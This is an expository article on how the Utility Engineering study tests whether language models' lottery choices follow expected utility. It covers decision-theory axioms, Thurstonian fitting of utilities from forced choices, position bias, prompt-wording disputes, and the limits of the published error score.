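# Testing whether language models' lottery choices follow from their utilities over sure outcomes

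## Expected utility and the question the test asks

Suppose a language model has made several thousand choices between pairs of described events, and a researcher has used those choices to assign each event a number, with higher numbers for events the model tends to pick. "You receive a kayak" gets 0.2 and "You receive a horse" gets 1.0. (Both events come from a real experiment, but the numbers are illustrative.) Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, assigns 0.6 to a gamble with a 50% chance of the kayak and a 50% chance of the horse, halfway between the values of its two possible results. The researcher can then include the gamble as an option in further choices and use those choices to calculate the model's number for it. A result of 0.6 would match the theory. A result of 0.3 would mean that the model values the gamble well below what its own valuation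 of kayaks and horses implies.

The test comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran it on a range of language models. Stating the test exactly requires a few terms from decision theory.

### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

A preference is a comparison between two options. If an agent ranks x above y, it prefers x to y, written x ≻ y; if it ranks them equally, it is indifferent, written x ∼ y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a view popular among economists equates preference with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers regard it as a judgement that explains the choice. The test can start from the economists' notion, which assumes less, because its raw data are choices between an option A and an option B. These choices are hypothetical, and the model doesn't receive what it picks. Mazeika and colleagues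 therefore call their data stated preferences, meaning answers to a direct question about which of two things the model would prefer.

A sure outcome is a described state of the world offered with certainty. The researchers' list includes small personal gifts ("You receive a kayak"), public events ("Global poverty rates decline by 10%"), and catastrophes such as an asteroid impact. A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one, such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". A sure outcome is therefore a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. In a standard lottery the prompt gives the probabilities, while in an implicit lottery, such as the result of a coming election, the model has to supply them from its own knowledge. Implicit lotteries are harder and have their own section below.

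A utility function U gives every option a number in such a way that U(x) > U(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. The expected utility property then ties the number for a lottery L to the numbers for its outcomes o, where p(o) is the probability of each outcome:

U(L) = Σ p(o) U(o)

For the gamble above, this gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6. If the probabilities change to 90% kayak and 10% horse, the expected utility falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28.

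Expected utility is an average of utilities, not of dollars. Say an agent's utilities for $0, $40 and $100 are 0, 0.5 and 1. A coin flip between $100 and nothing then has utility 0.5, the same as $40 in hand, even though its average payout is $50. Such an agent is cautious about money and still satisfies the expected utility property. Some experiments on language models apply a stricter standard, which is whether the model maximizes expected money. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, began their study of risk by setting the utility of a sum equal to the sum itself. They found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, switched sharply from the safe option to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payout overtook the safe amount. A model could fail to maximize expected money and still pass the test of Mazeika and colleagues.

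### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification for valuing a lottery at a weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. They started from preferences over lotteries, without assuming any utilities, and showed that these preferences look as if they came from maximizing an expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms.

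Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. This requirement is more questionable when the options have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that a rational agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and the same doubt applies to a list of options that ranges from kayaks to asteroids. In a forced-choice experiment, though, a model satisfies the axiom almost automatically, because it has to choose one of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most of the models it examines.

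Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The usual defence is that someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each trade and end up with the option they started with and less money.

Continuity and independence are the axioms that specifically concern risk. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so bad that an agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance. For example, people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, even if they recoil from the idea of risking death for $10. Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, mixing each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change their ranking, so whatever two gambles share should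 not affect which one is preferred.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility under a single utility function on the outcomes. The set of lotteries must contain every mixture of its members, and a lottery over lotteries must count as the simple lottery it reduces to. The theorem doesn't limit what the agent wants, so a model that preferred asteroid impacts to kayaks could satisfy every axiom. Abramowitz (2025) points out in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* that von Neumann and Morgenstern left open what the preferences over lotteries should be in any given setting.

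The theorem also provides a way to measure the utilities of sure outcomes from choices between lotteries and sure outcomes, whereas the test starts with those utilities and checks whether lottery choices follow from them. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how far apart the three are, we offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until it is as attractive as Bangkok for certain. If this happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and we set Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1, then Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

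### Order and distance

Without the lottery, any three numbers in the right order would represent the traveller's ranking equally well, such as 0, 0.75, 1 or 0, 0.01, 1. A scale on which only the order has meaning is called an ordinal scale.

The holiday lottery gives a stronger scale, which decision theorists call an interval or cardinal scale. The researcher can still choose the zero and the unit freely, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could sit at 1, 4 and 5 instead of 0, 3/4 and 1, but Bangkok has to lie three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Ratios of differences now have meaning, as they do for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The utilities in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem are on this kind of scale, so any two functions that fit the same agent differ only in zero and unit.

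Averaging utilities requires the stronger scale. The kayak is at 0.2 and the horse at 1.0, as before, and a third sure outcome, a cloud storage account, is at 0.5. A coin flip between the kayak and the horse has an average utility of 0.6, so the theory predicts that the model will prefer the coin flip to the storage account. If the storage account is at 0.9 instead, the theory predicts the opposite. Both sets of numbers put the three sure outcomes in the same order, so they are equally good on an ordinal scale. An ordinal scale therefore gives no definite prediction about this choice.

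Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in a remark that Abramowitz quotes, defined numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate." Numbers that only rank outcomes correctly do not meet this definition.

This matters for the test because Mazeika and colleagues introduce utility in its ordinal form. In their background section, complete and transitive preferences define a utility function "unique up to monotonic transformations", so any numbers in the same order represent the preferences equally well. Their averages also depend on the distances between utilities, which they get from a statistical model of how consistently a language model picks one outcome over another. The next section explains that model. Whether these distances are the right ones to average is a question for later.

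### Two ways to test expected utility

The older way to test the theory is to check one of its axioms using pairs of lotteries designed for the purpose. The most famous example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the encyclopedia's version, an organiser draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the four lotteries pay as follows.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
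| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because it removes any risk of winning nothing, and also prefer L3 to L4. No utilities for the three sums can produce both choices. Preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34 U($2,400) to exceed 0.33 U($2,500) + 0.01 U($0), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse. The last column is the same within each pair, so under independence it should not affect the agent's choice, and without it the two choices are identical.

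Such a check is appealing because it doesn't require measuring utilities; the contradiction holds whatever utility the agent assigns to $2,400. It is less useful for identifying which assumption failed. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that most readers blame independence, but that the philosopher Isaac Levi could explain the same choices by dropping the assumption that the agent can compare every pair of options.

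Psychologists have studied violations of this kind in people extensively, and their approach carries over easily to language models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, for example, Tak and colleagues wrote questions to probe all four axioms and measured the share of language models' decisions that complied. Compliance was higher when a model generated reasoning before it answered. Language models may suit the method better than people do. The number of possible axiom checks grows rapidly with the number of options, which exhausts human subjects, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) observes that researchers can generate synthetic problems and a model's responses to them cheaply and in bulk.

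Mazeika and colleagues test expected utility by prediction instead. They measure utilities from choices between sure outcomes, use those utilities to predict the value of each lottery, and compare the prediction with the value implied by the model's choices about the lottery. The test is informative because the two measurements are separate. In the holiday example, Bangkok's utility of 3/4 came from a lottery, so that lottery is worth 3/4 by construction. The kayak's utility of 0.2 came from comparisons with horses and cloud storage, so a lottery that includes the kayak could have any value. If that value matches the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, the numbers that describe the model's riskless choices also describe its risky ones.

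*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) is closer to the holiday method. It fits utility functions to a model's choices between a risky and a safe option, using shapes that range from a straight line to the curves of prospect theory (a theory of how people actually choose). It then infers the model's attitude to risk from a fitted curve that predicts those choices well. It therefore uses risky choices to determine the utilities, whereas *Utility Engineering* tests whether a model's utilities predict its risky choices.

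Another advantage of prediction is that it measures how far an agent's choices are from expected utility, whereas a single Allais pattern shows only that they violate it. Helzner argues that real decision makers only ever approximate the axioms, so an evaluation should report how closely their choices follow the standard rather than just label them "rational" or "not". The distance between a lottery's predicted and measured value is a graded result of this kind, although Helzner uses a different instrument. The disadvantage is that prediction depends on the distances between the utilities of the sure outcomes, while an axiom check uses only the order of the agent's choices. A prediction can therefore miss because those distances were measured wrongly, even if the agent handles risk correctly.

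### What the authors wanted to learn

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, examined whether language models are "merely parroting opinions" or have coherent values that shape their decisions. Many researchers had assumed that a model's expressed opinions were unrelated fragments of its training data. Lotteries were secondary to this larger question. The team first looked at whether a model's choices among sure outcomes fit any utility function at all, and then at whether that function behaves as it would in an agent that maximizes expected utility.

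The lottery test belongs to that later stage. Mazeika and colleagues care about it because the expected utility property links how an agent evaluates outcomes to how likely it thinks they are, and the two could easily be unrelated. A model might rank kayaks and horses with perfect consistency yet have no sensible way to trade a better prize against worse odds. In an appendix to the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, they connect the extension to lotteries with goal-directed behaviour under uncertainty, which worries people who work on AI risk.

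Their main claim is that the mean absolute error between a lottery's utility and the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities falls as models become more capable. That claim is based on models from 2023 and 2024.

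## Fitting utilities to choices between sure outcomes

The lottery test requires a numerical utility for every sure outcome, but a language model answers each question with only a single letter. Mazeika and colleagues repeat each question to find out how often the model picks one outcome over the other, then look for a single utility scale that would produce those frequencies. It is easier to rank the outcomes than to measure how far apart their utilities are.

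### From letters to choice shares

Each prompt describes two options as observations about the state of the world, asks which implied state the model would prefer, and tells it to reply with only "A" or "B". The model cannot call the options equal or ask what else is true in each world. Forcing a choice is useful because developers train chat models to hedge when asked for a value judgement. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, notes that a binary choice gets past the hedging, but warns that answers can change with the phrasing of a question and the order of its options.

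The researchers ask the model about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order. They sample at temperature 1.0, so the model draws each answer according to the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B". At temperature 0 it would always give the more probable letter, so repeating the question would reveal almost nothing.

Suppose the model picks the horse over the kayak nine times out of ten when the horse is Option A and seven times out of ten when it is Option B. The horse's choice share is then 16 out of 20, or 0.8. The fit uses only this combined share, so it does not account for how much the choice rates differed between the two orders.

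### The Thurstonian model

If the horse had a fixed utility of 1.0 and the kayak a fixed utility of 0.2, a model that always took the better option would choose the horse 20 times out of 20. To explain the four exceptions, Mazeika's team lets the utilities fluctuate. The idea goes back to psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) also bases its survey of a model's preferences on this law.

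In a Thurstonian model, each outcome has a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ and variance σ². Every choice involves a fresh draw for each of the two options, and the higher draw wins. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the two draws are independent, so the difference between them is normally distributed too, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability of choosing x over y is the probability that this difference is positive:

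P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which turns a distance into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84, and Φ(3) is nearly 1.

If the horse has a mean utility of 1.0 and the kayak 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5, the means differ by 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1. The model should then choose the horse with probability Φ(0.8), or 79%, which is about 16 times out of 20. If the means stayed the same but each variance were 2, the square root would be 2 and the probability would fall to Φ(0.4), or 66%.

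Fitting runs this calculation backwards. An algorithm starts from the known choice shares and adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to those shares. Each outcome's fitted utility is its resulting mean. Adding 5 to every mean would leave every prediction unchanged, and so would doubling all the means and standard deviations together. The zero and unit of the utility scale are therefore arbitrary, as they are on a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale.

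### Choosing which pairs to compare

The main experiments use 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 possible pairs. Comparing every pair, with 20 answers per pair, would take about 2.5 million answers from each language model. The researchers instead query 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, and choose most of them adaptively.

They start with a random graph in which every outcome appears in two pairs, query those 500 pairs, and fit a first rough set of utilities. Then they search the unused pairs for those whose fitted means are close together (the closest 10%) and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far (the lowest 20%). They query a random batch of up to 500 such pairs, refit the utilities to all the data, and repeat. If too few pairs meet both conditions, they relax the thresholds and, if necessary, fill the batch with random pairs. For 500 outcomes, the default settings give 17 rounds.

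Pairs with similar fitted utilities are more informative to ask about, because the model's choice is harder to predict. Once the first fit has put a horse and an asteroid impact at opposite ends of the scale, asking which one the model prefers adds little. Mazeika and colleagues report that the adaptive method is more accurate than random sampling with the same number of queries.

The finished fit estimates 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome, from 8,965 choice shares. Each outcome appears in about 36 comparisons on average. That is a reasonable amount of data for ranking outcomes, but some neighbours still end up in the wrong order. Readers who reran the released code found cases in which the fitted utilities put $600,000 above $800,000, which the model almost certainly wouldn't do if asked directly. One of them suggested building in the assumption that more money is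 better. The authors replied that they wanted to fit the data first and look for such patterns afterwards, that some swaps are normal in noisy data, and that querying every pair often puts all the sums of money in the right order. They had queried fewer pairs to save computing costs.

Their reply is fair for a study of broad rankings, but for a lottery between two sums of money, an error in the utility fitted to either sum directly shifts the lottery's predicted utility.

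### How well the fitted utilities predict new choices

To check the fit, the researchers set aside randomly chosen pairs and test whether the utilities predict the model's choices in those pairs. Utility-model accuracy is the percentage of these held-out pairs in which the model more often chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. Average confidence is calculated from the choices alone, as the share that went to the more popular outcome in each pair, averaged over all pairs. A 16-to-4 split counts as 80%.

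| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Utility-model accuracy | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |

The random answers come from a simulated respondent that outputs "A" or "B" with equal probability. Its confidence is above 50% because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly. The more frequent side gets 58.8% of the flips on average, almost exactly the reported figure. The 50.3% accuracy shows that 1,000 free parameters are not enough to make random answers look ranked, at least on pairs left out of the fit.

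GPT-4o's result is therefore good evidence that its choices follow a common order. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) also got good fits when it applied the same Thurstonian method separately to each combination of model and subject area. All 28 fits had a held-out accuracy above 85%, the study's threshold for a sanity check.

An accuracy of 92.0% supports the ranking of the outcomes but not their spacing. Accuracy depends only on which fitted mean in a pair is higher, so a pair that the model split 11 to 9 counts the same as one it split 20 to 0. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another would leave the accuracy unchanged as long as the outcomes stayed in the same order. Many of the held-out pairs are also easy to predict because they were chosen at random, and two random outcomes from a list that runs from kayaks to global catastrophes will often be far apart.

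### Where the distances come from

The spacing between utilities comes from pairs where the model's answers are mixed. If the model chooses the horse over the kayak 16 times out of 20, the formula places the horse's utility about 0.84 combined standard deviations, √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)), above the kayak's. If it chooses the horse only 12 times, the gap is about 0.25.

A split of 20 to 0 shows that the gap is large but doesn't determine its size. If the true probability of choosing the horse is 95%, the gap is 1.64 units, and a 20 to 0 split will still occur 36% of the time. If the probability is 99.9%, the gap is 3.09 units, and the same split will occur 98% of the time. A gap of 10 units would produce it almost always.

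The fit has to use intermediate outcomes to place outcomes that are far apart. A model may never choose a kayak over a fully furnished apartment in New York, but it may give mixed answers between the kayak and the cloud storage account, between the storage account and the horse, and so on up the scale. Adding up these small gaps gives the large one. This is another reason the adaptive method favors close pairs. If a stretch of the scale has few pairs with mixed answers, the estimate of its length is largely guesswork.

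The distances between utilities would be hardest to estimate for a perfectly consistent model. If a model always ranked all 500 outcomes in the same order, its utility-model accuracy could be excellent, but any utilities in that order would fit its choices, provided that the distances between them were large compared with the variances. Average confidence rises with general capability across the models that Mazeika and colleagues examined, so the more capable models give fewer of the mixed answers needed to estimate distances.

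Sampling adds some uncertainty even where answers are mixed. With 20 answers, an observed share of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.09. Shifting the share by one standard error would change the gap from 0.84 to about 0.55 or 1.2. Using many comparisons per outcome averages out part of this error. Mazeika and colleagues report that taking more than 20 answers per pair makes very little difference to the utilities. They also refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at different temperatures, and the mean utilities correlated above 0.99. Changing the number of samples mattered more, particularly for GPT-4o.

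A share of 0.8 can come from a small utility gap with small variances or a large gap with large variances, and only comparing the two outcomes with other outcomes can distinguish these cases.

### When the answer is "A" in both orders

Language models sometimes choose by position. Given a car and $3,000, GPT-4o answers "A" whichever is listed as Option A. Over 20 questions, with each order used ten times, it picks the car ten times and the money ten times, so the choice share is exactly 0.5 and the model is fitted as indifferent.

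Mazeika and colleagues argue that GPT-4o answers by position when it values the money and the car about equally. In both orders, GPT-4o chooses the money when they raise the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lower the sum to $1,000. Its answer depends on position only at sums in between. A person who has to pick one of two equally good options might also just take the first. The researchers also found that, across low-confidence pairs in general, GPT-4o tends to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to choose "B".

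They also compared utility models with and without averaging over the two orders, across a wide range of language models. Averaging gave much better accuracy on held-out pairs. They conclude that language models have learned to express indifference by always choosing the same letter.

But the improvement could also occur if a model has a real preference and a bias towards one position, and its answer depends on the sum of the two. Averaging would then improve accuracy by cancelling the bias and leaving the direction of the preference. The car example would also look the same, because only a large difference in value would outweigh the bias. In that case, the model may have a mild preference between the car and $3,000 that the bias hides, rather than being indifferent.

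The two explanations imply the same ranking of outcomes but different distances between their utilities. Suppose the true gap between horse and kayak is 0.8 units and the pull towards the first position is worth 2 units. The model then chooses the horse with probability Φ(2.8), or 99.7%, when the horse comes first, and with probability Φ(−1.2), or 11.5%, when it comes second. The average is 55.6%, which the formula would convert to a gap of only 0.14. For a pair with a true gap of 3 units, the same calculation gives an average of 92.1% and an inferred gap of 1.41. Averaging over the two orders therefore preserves the ranking but inflates the ratio between the gaps from just under four to about ten.

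Other researchers estimate the pull of position separately. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is similar to Thurstone's but uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one, and adds a term for position. It finds large position biases in several models and removes them from the reported scores. *DIAL* (2026), which studies language models as judges of text quality, derives when such a term can be distinguished from the items' own scores. Showing a pair in both orders is enough, because a difference in quality would favor the same text each time. Mazeika's team shows every pair in both orders, so their data would in principle allow the same correction if they kept the counts for each order.

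How much this matters depends on the language model. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers how much money models would trade for features of a product, found that Llama 3.2 3B always took the first option, Llama 3.3 70B showed a weaker bias, and GPT-4o showed little or none. It treats order bias as a habit of answering by position that undermines any estimate of a trade-off. That seems right for Llama 3.2 3B, because answers that depend only on position give no information about a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues likewise find that order effects become rare in larger models. Their reading of order effects as indifference is most plausible for those models, which answer by position only when two options are close in utility. However, those close pairs also determine the distances between utilities.

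### Is there one scale to find?

The Thurstonian model also assumes that inconsistent choices are noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes this. It tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a language model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. The study compares the number of violations with the number that noise alone would produce, and argues that the inconsistencies have structure, with groups of items that don't fit the overall order. The inconsistencies persist when the wording of the prompt and the order of the options stay fixed, so neither explains them.

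This is a serious challenge to a single scale, but part of it does not apply to the version of the model that Mazeika's team uses. According to the study, every random utility model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome can violate it. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.3 and 3. The formula predicts 88% for A over B and 57% for B over C, so strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 88% for A over C. The formula predicts only 63%, because C's utility varies so much.

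Whatever its variances, a Thurstonian model can't produce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Cycles are uncommon in GPT-4o's choices. Mazeika and colleagues give a log probability of −1.61 for a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes, which is about 2.5% if the logarithm is to base 10, as in their chart, compared with about 33% for random answers. One scale therefore describes most of GPT-4o's choices, but it is still unclear whether the exceptions cluster around particular kinds of outcome.

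### Disputes over the prompt and the answers

When the paper appeared, several readers doubted the researchers' interpretation of the answers. A person forced to choose between two strange scenarios might think the question misguided and pick one anyway, and that choice might not reflect what they would do in real life. The researchers replied that forced choices are standard in behavioural economics, that arbitrary picks show up as indifference in a random utility model, and that meaningless answers would not have produced such coherent utilities. Their last point is persuasive about consistency within the experiment, but it doesn't settle whether a model would act on the same utilities elsewhere. *AI Revealed Preferences* partly addresses this by making each model carry out the task it chose.

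Another dispute concerned how models interpret the prompt. A critic gave GPT-4o-mini a choice between a stranger being saved from a terminal illness and receiving $30. With the options in that order, the model assigned a 68% probability to choosing the money. Its explanation suggested that it was comparing two pieces of news, and it did not seem to think that choosing the money meant the stranger would die. People recover from illnesses every day, so on this reading one more recovery changes little, whereas an unexpected $30 is a pleasant surprise.

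The critic then rewrote the options so that each one also stated what would happen to the people in the other. With this wording, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between lives from different countries and religions. The critic concluded that rewording the options might leave the order of the utilities unchanged but that it changed their size.

Mazeika and colleagues answered that they had intended the options to be read as news, with each describing a change from some assumed baseline. The rewritten options described different states of the world, so they would expect different utilities. They also agreed that a model does not have one utility function for all circumstances, and mentioned that letting it reason before answering changes the results. Their paper lists the unstated baseline as a limitation because it makes utilities from different models harder to compare.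 For example, a model that already believes cancer has been cured might give little value to the observation that it has been. They report that this causes little distortion in practice.

The reply understates how much the critic's finding matters for the lottery test. The test relies on the numerical distances between utilities, and these were the part that changed. Utilities can reasonably change when the described states change, and the test doesn't need a utility function that holds across all wordings, as long as the language model interprets lotteries and sure outcomes in the same way within one wording.

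The $30 question also led to a dispute about sampling. When the authors tried the same prompt, GPT-4o-mini chose to save the life more than 95% of the time. When the critic repeated it, identical requests sometimes split about 60 to 40 in favour of the money and sometimes 90 to 10 in favour of the life, and the model seemed to stay in one of these states for a while. The authors had not noticed this and reported nearly identical results across separate runs of their experiments. The two sides did not resolve the disagreement. If the critic is right, 20 answers collected in quick succession may all reflect one temporary state, which would make the choice share less reliable than one based on 20 independent answers.

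### What the robustness checks cover

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the fitting under five kinds of variation:

- They translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for instance by asking which choice the model would select.
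- They replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2".
- They placed the question after long logs of unrelated software engineering work.

For each variation, they correlated the new fitted utilities with the others in the set. The correlations were high for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and much higher than for randomly generated utilities. In a separate check with the software logs, they tracked seven outcomes at ten points as the context grew and saw almost no drift.

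These results show that trivial features of the prompt don't determine the utilities. They don't contradict the critic's experiment, because none of the prompt variations describes what happens to the people in the other option. The correlation is also insensitive to small changes in the distances between nearby outcomes. Moving the cloud storage account from 0.5 to 0.9 was enough to reverse a predicted choice in the earlier example, but it would barely affect the correlation among 500 outcomes whose utilities range from roughly −3 to 3.

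All five checks, like those on temperature and sample size, compare the fitted utilities of sure outcomes. None recomputes the expected-utility error, so the paper doesn't show whether this error would stay the same in another language, with other labels or after a long context.

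## Placing lotteries on the scale and computing the error

To place a lottery on the same scale as the sure outcomes, the researchers have to offer it to the language model as an option and estimate its utility from the model's choices.

### Offering a lottery as an option

The forced-choice prompt can stay the same. Option A might be "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0", Mazeika and colleagues' example of a standard lottery, and Option B might be "You receive a kayak". As with the sure outcomes, comparing the lottery repeatedly with several other options gives it a mean and a variance in the Thurstonian model. The mean is the lottery utility.

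The fit treats the lottery as another item on the list. It does not use the probabilities in the text or the connection between this option and $100, so it could place the lottery anywhere, even above a sure $100. An agent with the expected utility property never values a lottery above its best outcome or below its worst. If a language model behaves this way, the pattern must come from the model's choices, because the fit does not impose it.

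The prompt suits lotteries less well than sure outcomes such as a kayak, because it asks which of two implied states of the world the model would prefer, and a coin flip that hasn't happened yet doesn't imply a definite state. The natural reading is a world in which the flip is still to come. A model that instead assumed the $100 would arrive would overvalue lotteries because of how it interpreted the question, whatever its attitude to risk. The example lottery also omits the "You receive" that begins many of the sure outcomes, so the options can differ in wording as well as odds. The effect of that difference is worth checking, because rewording the options changed the distances between utilities in the critic's experiment with GPT-4o-mini.

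### Fitting lotteries with the sure outcomes or after them

Mazeika and colleagues describe this step in one sentence. They start from the Thurstonian utilities and compute a lottery's utility "by querying the model's preferences". Two different procedures would match that description.

The researchers don't say how they placed lotteries on the scale. They could have kept the sure outcomes at the utilities estimated from riskless choices and estimated only each lottery's mean and variance. Or they could have added all the lotteries to the list of outcomes and fit everything together. They used the second method in a related experiment on corrigibility, which is a model's willingness to accept changes to its values. There they wrote new outcomes describing futures in which the model's preference between two things had flipped, then recomputed the utilities of the old and new outcomes together.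 They may have handled lotteries the same way.

A joint fit is convenient because it uses every comparison, including those between two lotteries, and requires relatively few additional comparisons. The default number of comparisons for N options is 2N log₂(N), so adding 100 lotteries to the 500 outcomes would raise the total from 8,965 to about 11,000.

The drawback of a joint fit is that the lotteries would help set the distances they are supposed to test. Large distances depend on the options in between, and some of those would be lotteries. Suppose a language model always prefers the New York apartment to the kayak, and few sure outcomes lie between them. Lotteries with a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of the apartment would fall between them too, and the model's mixed answers about those lotteries would partly determine how far apart the apartment and the kayak end up. With a few dozen lotteries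 among 500 outcomes the effect is probably small, but keeping the sure outcomes' utilities fixed would avoid it.

### The formula and its units

For n lotteries L₁ to Lₙ, where pᵢ(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery Lᵢ, the score is

expected-utility error = (1/n) Σᵢ | U(Lᵢ) − Σₒ pᵢ(o) U(o) |

The score is the average absolute difference between the lottery utility, which is the first term inside the bars, and the predicted utility, which is the second. Mazeika and colleagues label this score "Expected Utility Loss" in their chart. Every U in the formula appears to be a fitted mean. If so, the variances affect the score only by affecting the estimates of those means.

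The zero and the unit of the utility scale are both arbitrary. Moving the zero doesn't change the error, because it shifts the lottery utility and the predicted utility equally. But doubling every utility doubles the error, so an error of 0.2 has meaning only relative to a fixed unit.

A common way to set the scale is to standardize the utilities so that the fitted means have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An error of 0.2 is then a fifth of a standard deviation. Mazeika and colleagues don't state whether they did this. The largest of 500 random draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3 on average, so standardized utilities would probably have the range of −3 to 3 that they report, though other scalings could produce it too.

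Researchers must also decide which options to include when standardizing. Suppose they add 500 coin flips between random pairs of outcomes to 500 sure outcomes, and a language model values each flip at roughly the average utility of its two outcomes, as expected utility requires. These averages vary less than the utilities of the sure outcomes, so if the sure outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, all 1,000 options together would have a standard deviation of about 0.87. Standardizing over all 1,000 would then make every error about 15% larger than standardizing over the sure outcomes alone.

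### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, sure outcome A has a utility of 1.2 and sure outcome B has a utility of −0.4. Every option has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the combined standard deviation in any comparison is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71.

A coin flip between A and B has a predicted utility of 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.4. When the researchers pair it with a sure outcome at 0.1, the language model picks the coin flip in 60% of choices. Φ(0.25) is about 0.60, so the coin flip lies 0.25 combined standard deviations, or about 0.18, above the sure outcome. Its lottery utility is therefore about 0.28, and the error is 0.12.

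A lottery with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of B has a predicted utility of 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.8. The model chooses it over a sure outcome with utility 0.9 in 30% of choices. Since Φ(−0.52) is about 0.30, the lottery's utility on the scale is about 0.37 below the sure outcome's, at 0.53. This differs from the predicted 0.8 by 0.27, which is the error. The mean error over the two lotteries is about 0.20.

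The example takes each lottery's standard deviation as known, but a real fit has to estimate it along with the mean, and one comparison can't determine both. If both lotteries had a standard deviation of 1 and the sure outcomes' standard deviations stayed at 0.5, the same choices would put the coin flip at 0.38, with almost no error, and the 75/25 lottery at 0.31, with an error of 0.49. Further comparisons can distinguish these cases, but each one adds only a little information. Against a sure outcome at −0.5, the model should choose the coin flip 86% of the time if the coin flip's standard deviation is 0.5 and 79% of the time if it is 1, a difference of one or two answers out of 20.

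### Errors in utilities and errors in choices

The fitted utilities also predict which of the two lotteries the language model would choose. The predicted utilities are 0.4 apart, which gives the 75/25 lottery a probability of Φ(0.4/0.71), or 71%, of being chosen. The fitted lottery utilities are only 0.25 apart, which gives a probability of 64%. A mean error of 0.20 in utility therefore corresponds to an error of 7 percentage points in this choice. The choice error is modest because both lotteries have lower utilities than predicted, so the two shortfalls partly cancel when one utility is subtracted from the other.

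Other ways of valuing the lotteries have the same mean error and quite different consequences:

| How the language model values the lotteries | Coin flip | 75/25 lottery | Mean error | Probability of choosing the 75/25 lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly as predicted | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 71% |
| As in the worked example | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 64% |
| Both 0.20 too low | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 71% |
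| At the plain average of A and B, ignoring the odds | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Coin flip 0.20 too low, 75/25 lottery 0.20 too high | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 87% |

In this example, the published score does not distinguish a model that takes a flat 0.20 off every gamble from one that ignores the odds. Only the first responds correctly to a change in the odds, which is the central part of the task.

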